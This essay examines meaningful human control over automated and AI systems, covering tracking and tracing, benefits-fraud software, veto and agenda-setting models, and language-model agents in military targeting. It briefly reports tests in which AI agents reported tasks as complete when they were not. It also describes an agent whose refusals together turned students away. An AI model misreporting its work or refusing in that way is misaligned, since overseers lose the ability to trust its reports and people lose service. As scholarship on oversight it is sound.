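The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it as well as to facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. It can sometimes fail, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be.

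A system can produce good results without tracking human reasons. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have misclassified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A self-driving car can still be under meaningful human control if it ignores its driver's private interpretation of the traffic rules and follows the legislature's. The reasons may also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander culpable. By the same reasoning, the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut had control if they understood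 the drones and wanted everything in the area destroyed. Wood's account implies the same.

### Tracing

Tracing adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already used the term for cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink.

For a system to meet the condition, at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it must:

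- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects.

The same person has to satisfy both clauses of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group satisfies only one clause, which leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm and the programmers had the necessary knowledge.

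Together, the two conditions give duties to designers, deployers and users. Designers have to find out whose reasons matter and how reliably the system must follow them, and build the system so that users can check this without undue difficulty. Deployers must keep the system to settings it can handle, so a car that copes badly with cyclists might still be acceptable in a lane of its own. They must also train people and make sure they know what they will be responsible for. Users have to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. For example, airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency but may override. A pilot who skips a check of the system, and later finds that it leaves no way to avoid a collision, may be responsible because of the earlier omission. If the pilot did check but the designers or inspectors had failed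 in their own duties, the responsibility is theirs.

### Why an operator is neither required nor enough

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, require a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because neither of their conditions limits how far away the person can be in time or space. They agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that planning can keep a weapon under control after launch, but they doubt that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. A general would have to assess the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that place, the need for supervision, the chance of switching it off in time, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, and requiring a general to do this doesn't ensure that they can.

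A system can fail both conditions even with an operator in the loop. The operator may lack information, like the person at the fire button in Article 36's example, may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may be psychologically unable to react appropriately.

### Two versions of the benefits office

In the first version of the benefits office, an official still approves each sanction. The software adds up every wage report it finds, and the summary shows only the total, so the woman whose employer reported her wages twice seems to be hiding income.

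A second version of the office has no approval step. Before flagging anyone, the software checks for reports with the same employer, month and amount. It stops a payment only after the claimant has confirmed the extra income. In every other case the payment continues and a caseworker receives the full records. The head of the service has tested the software on old cases with known errors and knows which kinds of error remain. They can change the rules or switch the software off, and they accept that they will have to answer for wrongly stopped payments.

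To test for tracking, we can change one fact or reason at a time and see whether the outcome changes as it should.

| What is different | What should happen | With an approving official | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman has a second job and hid it | Payment stops | Payment stops | Payment stops once she confirms the job |
| Her employer reported the same wages twice | Payment continues | Payment stops | Payment continues |
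| The ministry decides that families with babies must get a month's warning | Warning comes first | Payment stops, because the summary doesn't mention children | Warning comes first, once the head has changed the rule |

In the version with the official, the machine gathers both wage reports correctly at the first step. At the second step, the software adds them up and loses the information that they are duplicates, and the summary at the third step doesn't restore it. The proposed sanction depends on the total. By the fifth step, the official sees the same page for an honest claimant as for a dishonest one and approves both sanctions, and the machine then stops both payments. The process leads to a sanction whether or not the claimant is honest, just as the viewer would have believed in Federer's victory either way.

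Tracing also fails, because nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it. The designers know that the software can't recognise duplicates, but they expect the official to catch them. The official knows they will answer for each approval, but believes the software has already removed the duplicates.

The more automated version does better on both conditions, though not necessarily well enough. The head's tests can only include errors that someone thought of. If nobody thought of two claimants sharing a name and a birthday, the software may merge their records, and it would not be tracking the relevant facts in those cases. The improvement comes from the new checks and the head's knowledge, not from removing the official. The office could have made the same changes and kept the approval step. Some writers would deny that the more automated version is under human control,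 since no person judges the individual case before a payment stops. That is a separate dispute about whether one fully automated step is enough to remove control.

### Near and distant reasons

An official who clicks "approve" has a reason for doing so, and even the first version of the office responds to that reason, because the payment stops. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) helps explain what is still missing by arranging reasons on a scale from near to distant. Near (proximal) reasons are simple and close in time to the action, such as the intention to brake now. Distant (distal) reasons are broader and originate earlier, such as the plan to get home safely or a society's traffic laws. A car can respond to every touch of the pedals without responding to the reasons for the trip. The official's reason for clicking is a near one, and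 the ministry's aim of paying people what the law entitles them to is a distant one.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for cases where human reasons conflict. A car should act on the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver, Lucy, asks to take over from her automated car, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive has come into conflict with the more distant reason of safety. Taking operational control away from Lucy makes the system more responsive to human reasons.

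### Motives and good reasons

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, while a normative reason actually counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone notices it. The official who stops the woman's payment is motivated by the belief that she hid income, but she hid nothing, which is a normative reason not to stop it. Much of the literature had described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that systems have to track normative reasons, because guidance control was always about those. The agoraphobic is motivated by fear and lacks control because they can't act on the good reason to go outside.

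The choice affects the verdict on a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it tracks the commander's motives. But it does not respond to the law of war, which gives the commander strong normative reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it should therefore fail the tracking condition, which would put a deliberate war crime outside meaningful human control, an awkward result for a theory meant to explain who is responsible.

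Kozlovski raises a different difficulty. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they will gamble away their child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet it seems right for the car to refuse an order to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Requiring the car to track only good reasons does not distinguish the two cases. We also need a way to determine which good reasons the car should respond to.

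Veluwenkamp himself noticed that normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. On many consequentialist views, whatever makes the world better is a reason for everybody. If a system follows such reasons, it isn't following any one person's reasons more than another's, so knowing which reasons it tracks can't help identify who is responsible. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that reasons attach to people through their roles. A duty of confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that hold for everyone, but it binds a particular researcher as a member of a particular institution. They accept that this reply works only where somebody occupies a suitable role.

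### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot carry out the instruction "respond to the relevant reasons." In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) derive four more concrete properties. They illustrate these with an automated car and with software that scores recorded job interviews on applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice.

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The moral version adds where and how the system ought to operate, and could tell the car to stay off flower beds but leave the choice of destination alone.
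2. People and machines have compatible representations of the task, the context and each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, employer, applicant and software need to mean the same thing by "teamwork".
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
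4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it, and after any outcome it should be easy to find the decisions that led to it.

The third property rules out using people as scapegoats. A manager may have the final say over hiring but, without a real part in assessing candidates, be able to do little more than sign off on the software's recommendations. The benefits official likewise has the authority to refuse a sanction but can't use it well when an honest case and a dishonest one look identical.

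Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each comes in degrees, and how much of each is enough has to be worked out for each system.

### Agents that plan for themselves

AI agents make tracking harder because many small actions, each defensible, can add up to something nobody wanted. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent turns down meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot already being taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The head cares a great deal about supervising students but could not have spotted the problem from any single refusal. Approving every action would defeat the point of having an agent, and occasionally reviewing overall patterns is too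 coarse a check to protect what the head cares about.

Baum and colleagues therefore base their account of tracking on distant reasons. Before the agent starts, the person who deploys it writes a "normative agenda" that states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules give no answer, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. Afterwards, the person compares the record of the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, the head of the group might realise only after seeing the week's refusals that the agenda should cover supervision. This process requires technology that can hold reasons with exceptions rather than a flat list of rules, keep records that a human can read, and put revisions into effect promptly.

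Baum and colleagues rebuild tracing as "strict moral answerability". Whoever sets the agenda owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. A student who lost supervision can demand the explanation. The head may be able to justify the refusals, or to excuse them as an oversight that nobody could reasonably have avoided. Blame is appropriate only if both answers fail. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view, arguing that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid in the situation. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm.

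Strict answerability closes the responsibility gap more firmly than the 2018 tracing condition, but it moves further from control. The tracing condition required someone who understands the system. Strict answerability can require an explanation from a careful person whom the agent took completely by surprise, and who may have been unable to prevent the harm.

Baum and colleagues partly meet this worry by making demands on the technology too. They hold the provider accountable if its software fails to follow a reasonable agenda, and say organisations should postpone high-risk uses if no available agent can meet the technical requirements. They think current agents mostly fall short, and cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. So far, their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, not several people who share the supervision or agents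 that negotiate with each other.

### When reasons conflict or change

Kozlovski argues that this approach neglects a common situation in which reasons don't settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. More information wouldn't help, because there is no common unit for comparing them. An officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages faces the same problem in weighing justice, deterrence and reconciliation. A scale of near and distant reasons would settle such cases only if someone gave each reason an invented number, which would be falsely precise.

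Tracing has the same problem. Suppose software recommends patient A over patient B for a donated organ and cites A's age. Other factors favour B, and the reasons taken together don't settle which patient should get it. A doctor who knows only about the age can say that A was an acceptable choice but can't explain why the software recommended A over B.

Kozlovski mentions several possible responses. Designers could replace a vague standard with one precise version of it, people could commit themselves to one of the acceptable options, or the software could decline to make a recommendation. Kozlovski leaves open whether the first two can be made to fit the account, and software that declined every hard case might be of little use. But the tracking condition does not require a single best answer. A benefits system that always pays honest claimants and never ignores hardship is responding to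 reasons, even if a stricter and a more lenient policy would both have been acceptable. Because the reasons conflict, a person must choose the policy and be able to defend it, and the choice must not be left to the software without anyone noticing.

Reasons can also change while people work with a system. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, discusses artists who discover what they want only by rejecting or revising what an image generator gives them. A system that held them to their first instruction would track a reason they no longer had. A system could also learn an artist's past preferences, offer more of the same and gradually narrow what the artist asks for. It would then match the artist's wishes more and more closely because it had shaped them. Cao therefore requires that people can reflect on their changing reasons and that rejecting an output can redirect the work, and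 the number of times someone clicks "regenerate" does not show that either condition is met.

### How to measure responsiveness

Engineers and regulators need to know whether a given system meets the conditions. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) writes that nobody had yet turned the idea into a sufficiently general method, and proposes a framework for doing so. The most concrete earlier work that Calvert reviews, on automated driving, divides the driving system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

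That score measures tracing. An office can partly measure tracking too, by giving its software altered cases, as in the table above, and counting how often the outcome changes correctly. This works for facts, such as a duplicated wage report, but less well for values, because testers first have to agree on the correct outcome, and people who disagree about the policy will mark the same result differently. Paperwork is a poor substitute for these tests. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas, logs and inspection schedules can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does.

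### People who answer without power

Tracing might also pick out someone who could not have changed anything. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive with the final say over hiring, who rejects an applicant named April because an accredited system recommended doing so. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert justifiably believes it isn't biased. An investigation that looked only at who signed off on the decision would find Herbert responsible.

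The account handles this case well. Herbert isn't in a position to understand what the system does, so he fails the first clause of the tracing condition. Unless someone else satisfies both clauses, the process is not under meaningful human control, and naming Herbert doesn't change that.

In a harder case, an engineer at the benefits office knows that the software counts duplicate wages, has warned management three times, and expects the public to blame the technical staff when the error comes to light. She has no authority to alter the software or switch it off. Yet she satisfies the literal wording of both clauses of the tracing condition, because they require understanding but not power over the system.

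Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly intended more, since they write that tracing is not only for finding someone to blame and that it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues makes this requirement explicit, and the engineer's case would violate it because her responsibility would exceed her authority. The definition needs this requirement because an organisation could otherwise meet the tracing condition by employing one well-informed person and ignoring her.

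## Whether one fully automated step removes human control of the whole process

The redesigned benefits office tracks human reasons better than the original, but a strict critic would say that it is not under meaningful human control because it has no approving official. On this view, a single fully automated step removes meaningful human control of the whole process, whatever people do in the others, because such control requires human judgement at every step.

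Writers who worry about automated steps tend to defend something weaker than the claim that one such step removes human control of the whole process. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a blogger who builds AI tools in government, comes close to that claim. The example is public consultations, in which somebody has to decide which themes each reply raises. Often there is no single right answer, and any set of labels loses information. Because the labels influence which policies later seem reasonable, benjosaur argues that automating them takes away part of the final decision, though not all of it. benjosaur also accepts that automating a step that requires no judgement, such as forwarding a certain report to a certain address, may do no harm. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, reaches severe conclusions about AI in military targeting,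 but expressly denies that humans must make the decision at every step.

The strict claim is still worth testing because a single automated step can weaken human control by losing information, limiting the options, or changing the meaning of an order that someone has already approved.

### Information that never reaches the reviewer

Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 cases, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its software flags 100 cases, and 40 of these are fraudulent. An official who can open the full file on each flagged claimant and never makes a mistake will clear the 60 innocent people. The other ten frauds are among the 900 cases that nobody opens. The software alone has decided those 900 cases, even though the office can truthfully say that an official approves every sanction.

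A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why a better official would not help. Let X be the facts of a case, Y the machine's output and Z the official's decision. If the official learns about X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Later steps can preserve or lose information that Y contains about X, but they cannot add to it.

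In the example, the uncertainty about whether a given claimant is a fraudster is 0.286 bits. The flag removes 0.110 bits, or 38 per cent, and an official who sees only the flag cannot remove more. A perfect official who also has the files on the 100 flagged claimants can remove 72 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is entirely about the 900 unflagged claimants.

The inequality doesn't show that the lost information was important. A summary that omits the colour of a claimant's front door loses information but harms no one. The problem also isn't specific to machines, since a clerk who set aside 900 files would leave the official equally ignorant of them. And the inequality applies only if the official has no other way to learn the facts.

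The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how much harm a slow second route to information can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the cathedral's alarm system, which was not AI, sent its monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. Nobody could work out the location from the message, so a guard had to climb to the attic and look before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard went to the attic of the building next door, and the brigade got its call more than half an hour after the first alarm.

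Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the same theory to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome. For a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the last word to an operator, they define the operator's share of causal responsibility as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the machine classified the object. If the machine's classification already tells us what will happen, the operator's share is zero.

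In their model, the operator and the machine observe different properties of the object, and a rational operator combines the two. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. Above three times, it is close to zero. Deferring to a much better instrument is rational, so a low share doesn't mean the operator is lazy or gullible. The result is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it. The share is larger when the operator and the machine's designers strongly disagree about how bad each kind of error is, because the operator then has a reason to disregard good advice.

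In the benefits office, the perfect official who opens all 100 flagged files has a share of 40 per cent by this formula. But an official who tossed a coin over each flagged case would have a share of 35 per cent, because the formula counts all variation the machine doesn't explain as a human contribution. Douer and Meyer avoid this in their calculations by assuming a rational operator. A low share is therefore good evidence that a person has little influence, but someone can have a high share without using their influence well.

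### Vetoes, choices and amendments

An official who can read every file may still have little control if a machine determines what they can decide. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) provides the classic model of this problem. A "setter", such as a school superintendent who wants as large a budget as possible, puts one proposal to the voters. They can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, they get a fallback that the setter doesn't control.

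Suppose a benefits official thinks a proven offence deserves a five-week loss of benefits, and dislikes a sanction that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount. If the official refuses the machine's proposal, there is no sanction. Zero and ten weeks are both five weeks from the official's ideal, so the official will accept any proposal up to ten weeks, counting a tie as a yes, as Romer and Rosenthal do. In general, someone whose ideal is v and whose fallback is a lower value q will accept anything from q to 2v − q. With a fallback of three weeks, the official would accept at most seven.

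The setter can get more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval, because they could then refuse a proposal and still have the service.

Software has no desire for long sanctions, so it is not a setter in the full sense. But the official's veto has the same gap either way. A nine-week proposal will pass whether a minister made the software harsh on purpose or a programmer made a mistake. How much the official can correct depends on what they may do besides refuse:

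| The official may | The machine offers | The claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | Ten weeks | Ten weeks |
| Choose from a short list or refuse | Eight, nine or ten weeks | Eight weeks |
| Choose from the full range | Anything from zero to ten weeks | Five weeks |
| Amend the proposal | Ten weeks | Five weeks |

A choice is therefore only as valuable as the options offered. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) asked which options a self-interested proposer would offer to someone whose wishes it doesn't know. If the risk of a veto is high enough, the proposer does best to offer everything between the status quo and its own favourite outcome. The other side then often gets exactly what it wants, and the proposer's advantage largely disappears. When the two sides are more likely to agree, the proposer fears a veto less and offers less choice.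 By the same reasoning, a software company whose customers nearly always accept its proposals has little incentive to build in alternatives.

The ability to amend a proposal seems better still, but only if the amended version is final. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can make successive proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. The setter gets their favourite outcome regardless of the starting point, even if the voters look ahead. The result is about legislatures whose members want different things, as when they divide a budget. It would not apply to a single official with fixed wishes, who would never accept something worse than what they already had. A committee voting on an agent's successive drafts would have more reason to worry.

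All of this assumes that the official understands the options. Whoever controls the options has more power when the official lacks information about them. Lupia (1992) found conditions under which, if one setter makes all the proposals, any uncertainty among voters leaves them choosing between the status quo and the setter's favorite option, neither of which has to be close to what any voter wants. Similarly, if a summary proposes only a "standard sanction", the official may not know whether it means ten weeks or twenty, and then even the ten-week ceiling no longer holds.

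Chiodo and colleagues draw similar distinctions using computability theory. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult during a computation. A question to the human is "real" only if the answer can affect which output the program produces, and the power to stop the program doesn't count. They illustrate three arrangements with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the planner suggests one route and the driver takes it or ignores it.
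- In an endpoint action, the driver chooses among several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient.
- In an involved interaction, the driver says they want to visit their sibling. The planner asks when they are travelling and what they need to bring, and may end up suggesting the train or a different day.

The benefits official, who can only approve or refuse, is a trivial monitor in this sense. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety and human agency, though it is the hardest to predict. A menu could in theory replace any fixed series of questions, but replacing 20 yes-or-no questions would take a menu of more than a million options. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that the number of questions is weak evidence of human control, since a program can be designed to collect a person's judgement without using it.

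A system can also restrict people by defining what the decision is about. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), these systems turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. An official who can cut a sanction from ten weeks to five may have nowhere to record that the claimant misunderstood the form and needs help with it instead.

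### Orders that a machine has to interpret

Even an official with full information and a free choice normally leaves a machine to carry out the decision. Suppose the official approves an order to stop the payment and recover the debt. The software still has to determine whether to stop one benefit or all of them, whether to start today or at the end of the month, and whether to recover the debt at once or in instalments. The official's approval is compatible with all eight combinations of these choices.

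In conventional software, a programmer has usually settled these questions in advance, but an AI agent may answer them differently each time. If carrying out an order takes 20 steps, and each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of departing from what the official meant, about 18 per cent of approved orders will go wrong in at least one step. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, distinguishes the final choice to use an AI system's output from control over the action that output implements.

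More approvals during execution could help, but someone or something must decide when to ask for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An "observer" can only read the agent's activity logs and use an emergency off switch. For approvers, the framework leaves open how to detect consequential actions that the user didn't list beforehand, and how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless. If the agent itself classifies actions as consequential or routine, it works like the fraud filter, and the approver never sees the consequential actions it misclassifies as routine.

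### Why the strict claim proves too much

These mechanisms explain how one automated step can do serious damage, but the strict claim is that every automated step does. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines process automation as giving a machine at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks. Under the strict claim, no process that fits this definition could be under meaningful human control. For example, a court would lose control of its cases if software forwarded each new filing to the right judge.

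Automated steps are also much older than AI. Liu and Xu's history of automation describes a stage when engineers designed a system's logic offline, operators monitored it as it ran, and people largely kept control. Under the strict claim that one fully automated step removes human control of the whole process, hardly any modern institution would be under human control, so nobody could use the claim to tell a well-run benefits office from a reckless one.

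Like the idea of a loop, the strict claim depends on how someone draws the diagram. When an official opens a file on a computer, the computer retrieves it in a fully automated step. We could instead treat opening and reading the file as one step, which a human performs with a tool. Under the strict claim, the office would then go from lacking human control to having it, even though nothing about the office has changed. As Chin and colleagues argue, human control is not binary. For example, a manager may control how many cases the office investigates without controlling which claimants come under suspicion.

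Approving each automated step separately does not ensure that the whole process is under human control. *When Not to Automate* (2026) gives the example of a loan application with five steps: digitising the documents, verifying the applicant's identity, fetching a credit report, scoring the application and generating an offer. Each step looks safe to automate by itself, but automating all five leaves no point at which anyone could recover from an error. The paper's proposed protocol therefore calculates the automated share of a process, weighting each step by how long it takes. It warns of "automation debt" when that share is too high, unless at least one human intervention point with a basis in regulation remains.

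The warning about combined steps is sound, but the remedy is too easy to satisfy. The benefits office has a point where a human can intervene, yet it still leaves 900 claimants to the machine. Weighting steps by time can also mislead, because a filter that takes a fraction of a second may determine more of the outcome than all the other steps together.

### When an automated step is harmless

An automated step can leave human control intact if people have fully specified its rule, if they can easily check its output, if its effects are bounded, or if someone can undo those effects in time.

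A fully specified rule leaves no decisions to the machine. The court's software can send every tax case to the tax judge because people have already decided where tax cases go. But the software that counted a woman's wages twice was also following a precise rule, which nobody had meant to apply to duplicates. A rule keeps people in control only if whoever wrote it would accept its results in all the cases likely to arise. Many tasks that people now give to language models, such as summarising, don't meet this condition, because different summaries of a file can all be accurate.

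Checking is quick when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. A machine might search a million records for a claimant's missing payslip, and a caseworker could confirm in seconds that it had found the right one, without knowing how the search worked. But this kind of check doesn't reveal what the machine left out. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 files for possible fraud, and each file takes ten minutes to check. An official needs about 17 hours to check the flagged files, and another 150 hours to check the rest for cases the filter missed. If the official checks them all, the filter has saved no work. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes the general point that if there were enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, there would be no need to automate.

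Limiting the effects of an automated step limits the harm an error can do. A ministry might let its software withhold at most £5 a week from a claimant until a person has looked at the case. The ministry also has to limit the total, because £5 a week from 100,000 people comes to £26 million a year. The research head's agent caused a similar problem without any single large error, because its refusals were each sensible but together turned students away.

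The last condition, that someone can undo the step in time, depends on the victim's situation as well as on the software. The ministry can repay a stopped benefit, but repayment comes too late for a claimant who has already lost their home. Someone also has to notice the error. The redesigned office makes this easier by asking claimants about the extra income while they are still receiving the benefit.

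### What access to the raw cases repairs

Asking claimants first helps those whom the software has wrongly flagged, but it doesn't reveal the frauds that the software missed, because the fraudsters have no reason to complain. To find those, the office needs information that the software hasn't filtered. It could choose 90 of the 900 unflagged cases at random and have an official read the complete files. Since ten of the 900 are frauds, the official will find one on average.

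This lets the office estimate how many frauds the software misses, though not very precisely. A check of 90 files will find no frauds about 35 per cent of the time. A year of monthly checks on batches like this one should find about twelve, which is a much better basis for deciding whether to make the filter more sensitive. The office has then regained control over its error rate but not over each case, because after an average check nine frauds are still undetected and 810 files unread.

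How much this matters depends on what happens to the people the filter passes over. In the benefits office, they keep their payments, and a missed fraud costs public money that the state may later recover. If the same software instead selects 100 of 1,000 job applicants for interview, the other 900 lose their chance without anyone reading their applications. The company can learn from a random check that it is rejecting good candidates, but the check does little for a good candidate outside the sample.

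Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, call attention to selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but some of the people it affects receive none. Clyde describes a similar arrangement on social networks, where software identifies posts that look suspicious, then decides which to delete at once and which to send to a human moderator. Moderators control neither of these steps, however carefully they judge the posts they receive.

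Binns and Veale wrote about a European rule on automated decisions, and courts have since had to consider whether a preparatory score can itself be a decision. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, thinks their most significant point may be that the rule applies only to the final decision and doesn't account for how earlier automated decisions shape the choices of the person who makes it.

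Douer and Meyer likewise conclude that people have a significant share in the outcome only when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as independent information or a better ability to choose actions. By that standard, spending a few hours reviewing randomly chosen files could give people more control than adding a second signature to the machine's summary.

### Language-model agents in military targeting

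Davidovic's paper is about AI agents in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Armed forces collect more drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages than people can analyse quickly, so they use data fusion software to combine it all into one picture. Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril, does this with AI. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model, and says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with using agents for data fusion. But in January 2026, a US defence strategy called for agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

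With older fusion software, people have to define in advance what it should look for. A commander could tell an agent in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent might notice that three cameras had picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and work out which truck was the most likely. Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, each of which also takes judgement away from people:

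- Initiative: the agent determines when it has enough evidence, whether to task another sensor, and when to consult a human.
- Interpretation: it reconciles conflicting reports, and it also interprets its own instructions, including any rule about when to consult a human.
- Goal-oriented behaviour: it divides a commander's order into smaller goals and changes their priority as the situation develops.
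- Dynamic memory: its past observations affect what it does next. If tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a less certain identification the next time.

Such an agent can weaken control in all the ways described above. It discards most of the data before anyone sees it, can recommend what to attack and with which weapon, and reinterprets the commander's intentions as it carries them out.

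Davidovic's minimum standard is that an ordinary explanation of why an attack hit this target and not another must include human judgement. An attack can fail this standard even if it could not have happened without someone's approval. Davidovic imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder, and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out that the suspect has an alibi supported by video, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the error, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. In a plain-language summary, Davidovic compares the agent to the officer, and says that the human who approves a strike is "reasoning over a reality the machine already constructed".

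The comparison illustrates well how information can be lost, but it doesn't show that the source must be human. Commanders have always depended on information that other people assembled, and a careless analyst can also omit a decisive fact. But an analyst's judgement is human judgement, so it can provide the explanation that Davidovic asks for, and an investigator can question the analyst about it. The prosecutor might also have discovered the alibi by asking for the whole file. When an agent processes huge amounts of data in real time, Davidovic thinks that people could not make such a check without another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. The people supervising that tool would judge whether the agents were working as expected, not whether the evidence justified the strike.

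Some critics would reply that people exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that human judgement can come early, but argues that it can be too far removed from the outcome to serve its purposes. Davidovic doesn't specify exactly how far that is. An agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans based on its memory may do things that neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions can explain. Wood's defence of advance judgement would not easily cover such an agent, since it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

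The agent also meets none of the four conditions for a harmless step. Nobody has fully specified how it will weigh a blurred image against an intercepted message, a person cannot easily check what it discarded, the effects may include many deaths, and no one can undo them. A program that converts radar coordinates into map coordinates is equally automated and part of the same kill chain, but it follows a rule that people set in advance and can test.

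Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how often agents leave out decisive facts. An agent that made fewer such errors than overworked analysts might save civilian lives, so the argument doesn't establish that data fusion by agents is less safe than fusion by analysts. The argument is stronger on responsibility, because it is hard to blame a commander for a missing fact that the commander could not have known about.

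Davidovic considers a ban on these uses but rejects it as unrealistic. Davidovic instead recommends that governments stop relying on nominal human involvement as a central safeguard, develop new ways of testing agents, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Davidovic also recommends technical safeguards, including parts of the system's instructions that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule might require human review whenever two sensors give conflicting readings on whether a vehicle is military. The agent could then no longer decide whether to refer the conflict to a human, though the reviewer would still need access to the sensor data.

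### The version of the claim that survives

A defensible version of the claim has to consider what the automated step settles. One fully automated step removes meaningful human control over a matter if it in effect settles that matter, and if none of the following is true:

- People settled the matter beforehand, through a rule whose results they understand and accept.
- A limit keeps the possible harm, in each case and in total, within what people have knowingly accepted.
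- Someone with the authority to intervene can discover an error and reverse it in time, using information that the step has not filtered.

One fully automated step removes human control of the whole process if that step decides the matter over which people demanded control. If a ministry wants to keep fraud below a certain level, it can remain in control while using a filter with regular random checks, even though officials never read most of the files. If the law guarantees every job applicant a human judgement, using the same filter violates that guarantee for 900 out of 1,000 applicants. And if people demand control over whom a military attacks, an agent that in effect selects the target has taken that control away, even when a commander approves the strike.

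## How legal texts treat decisions that are partly automated

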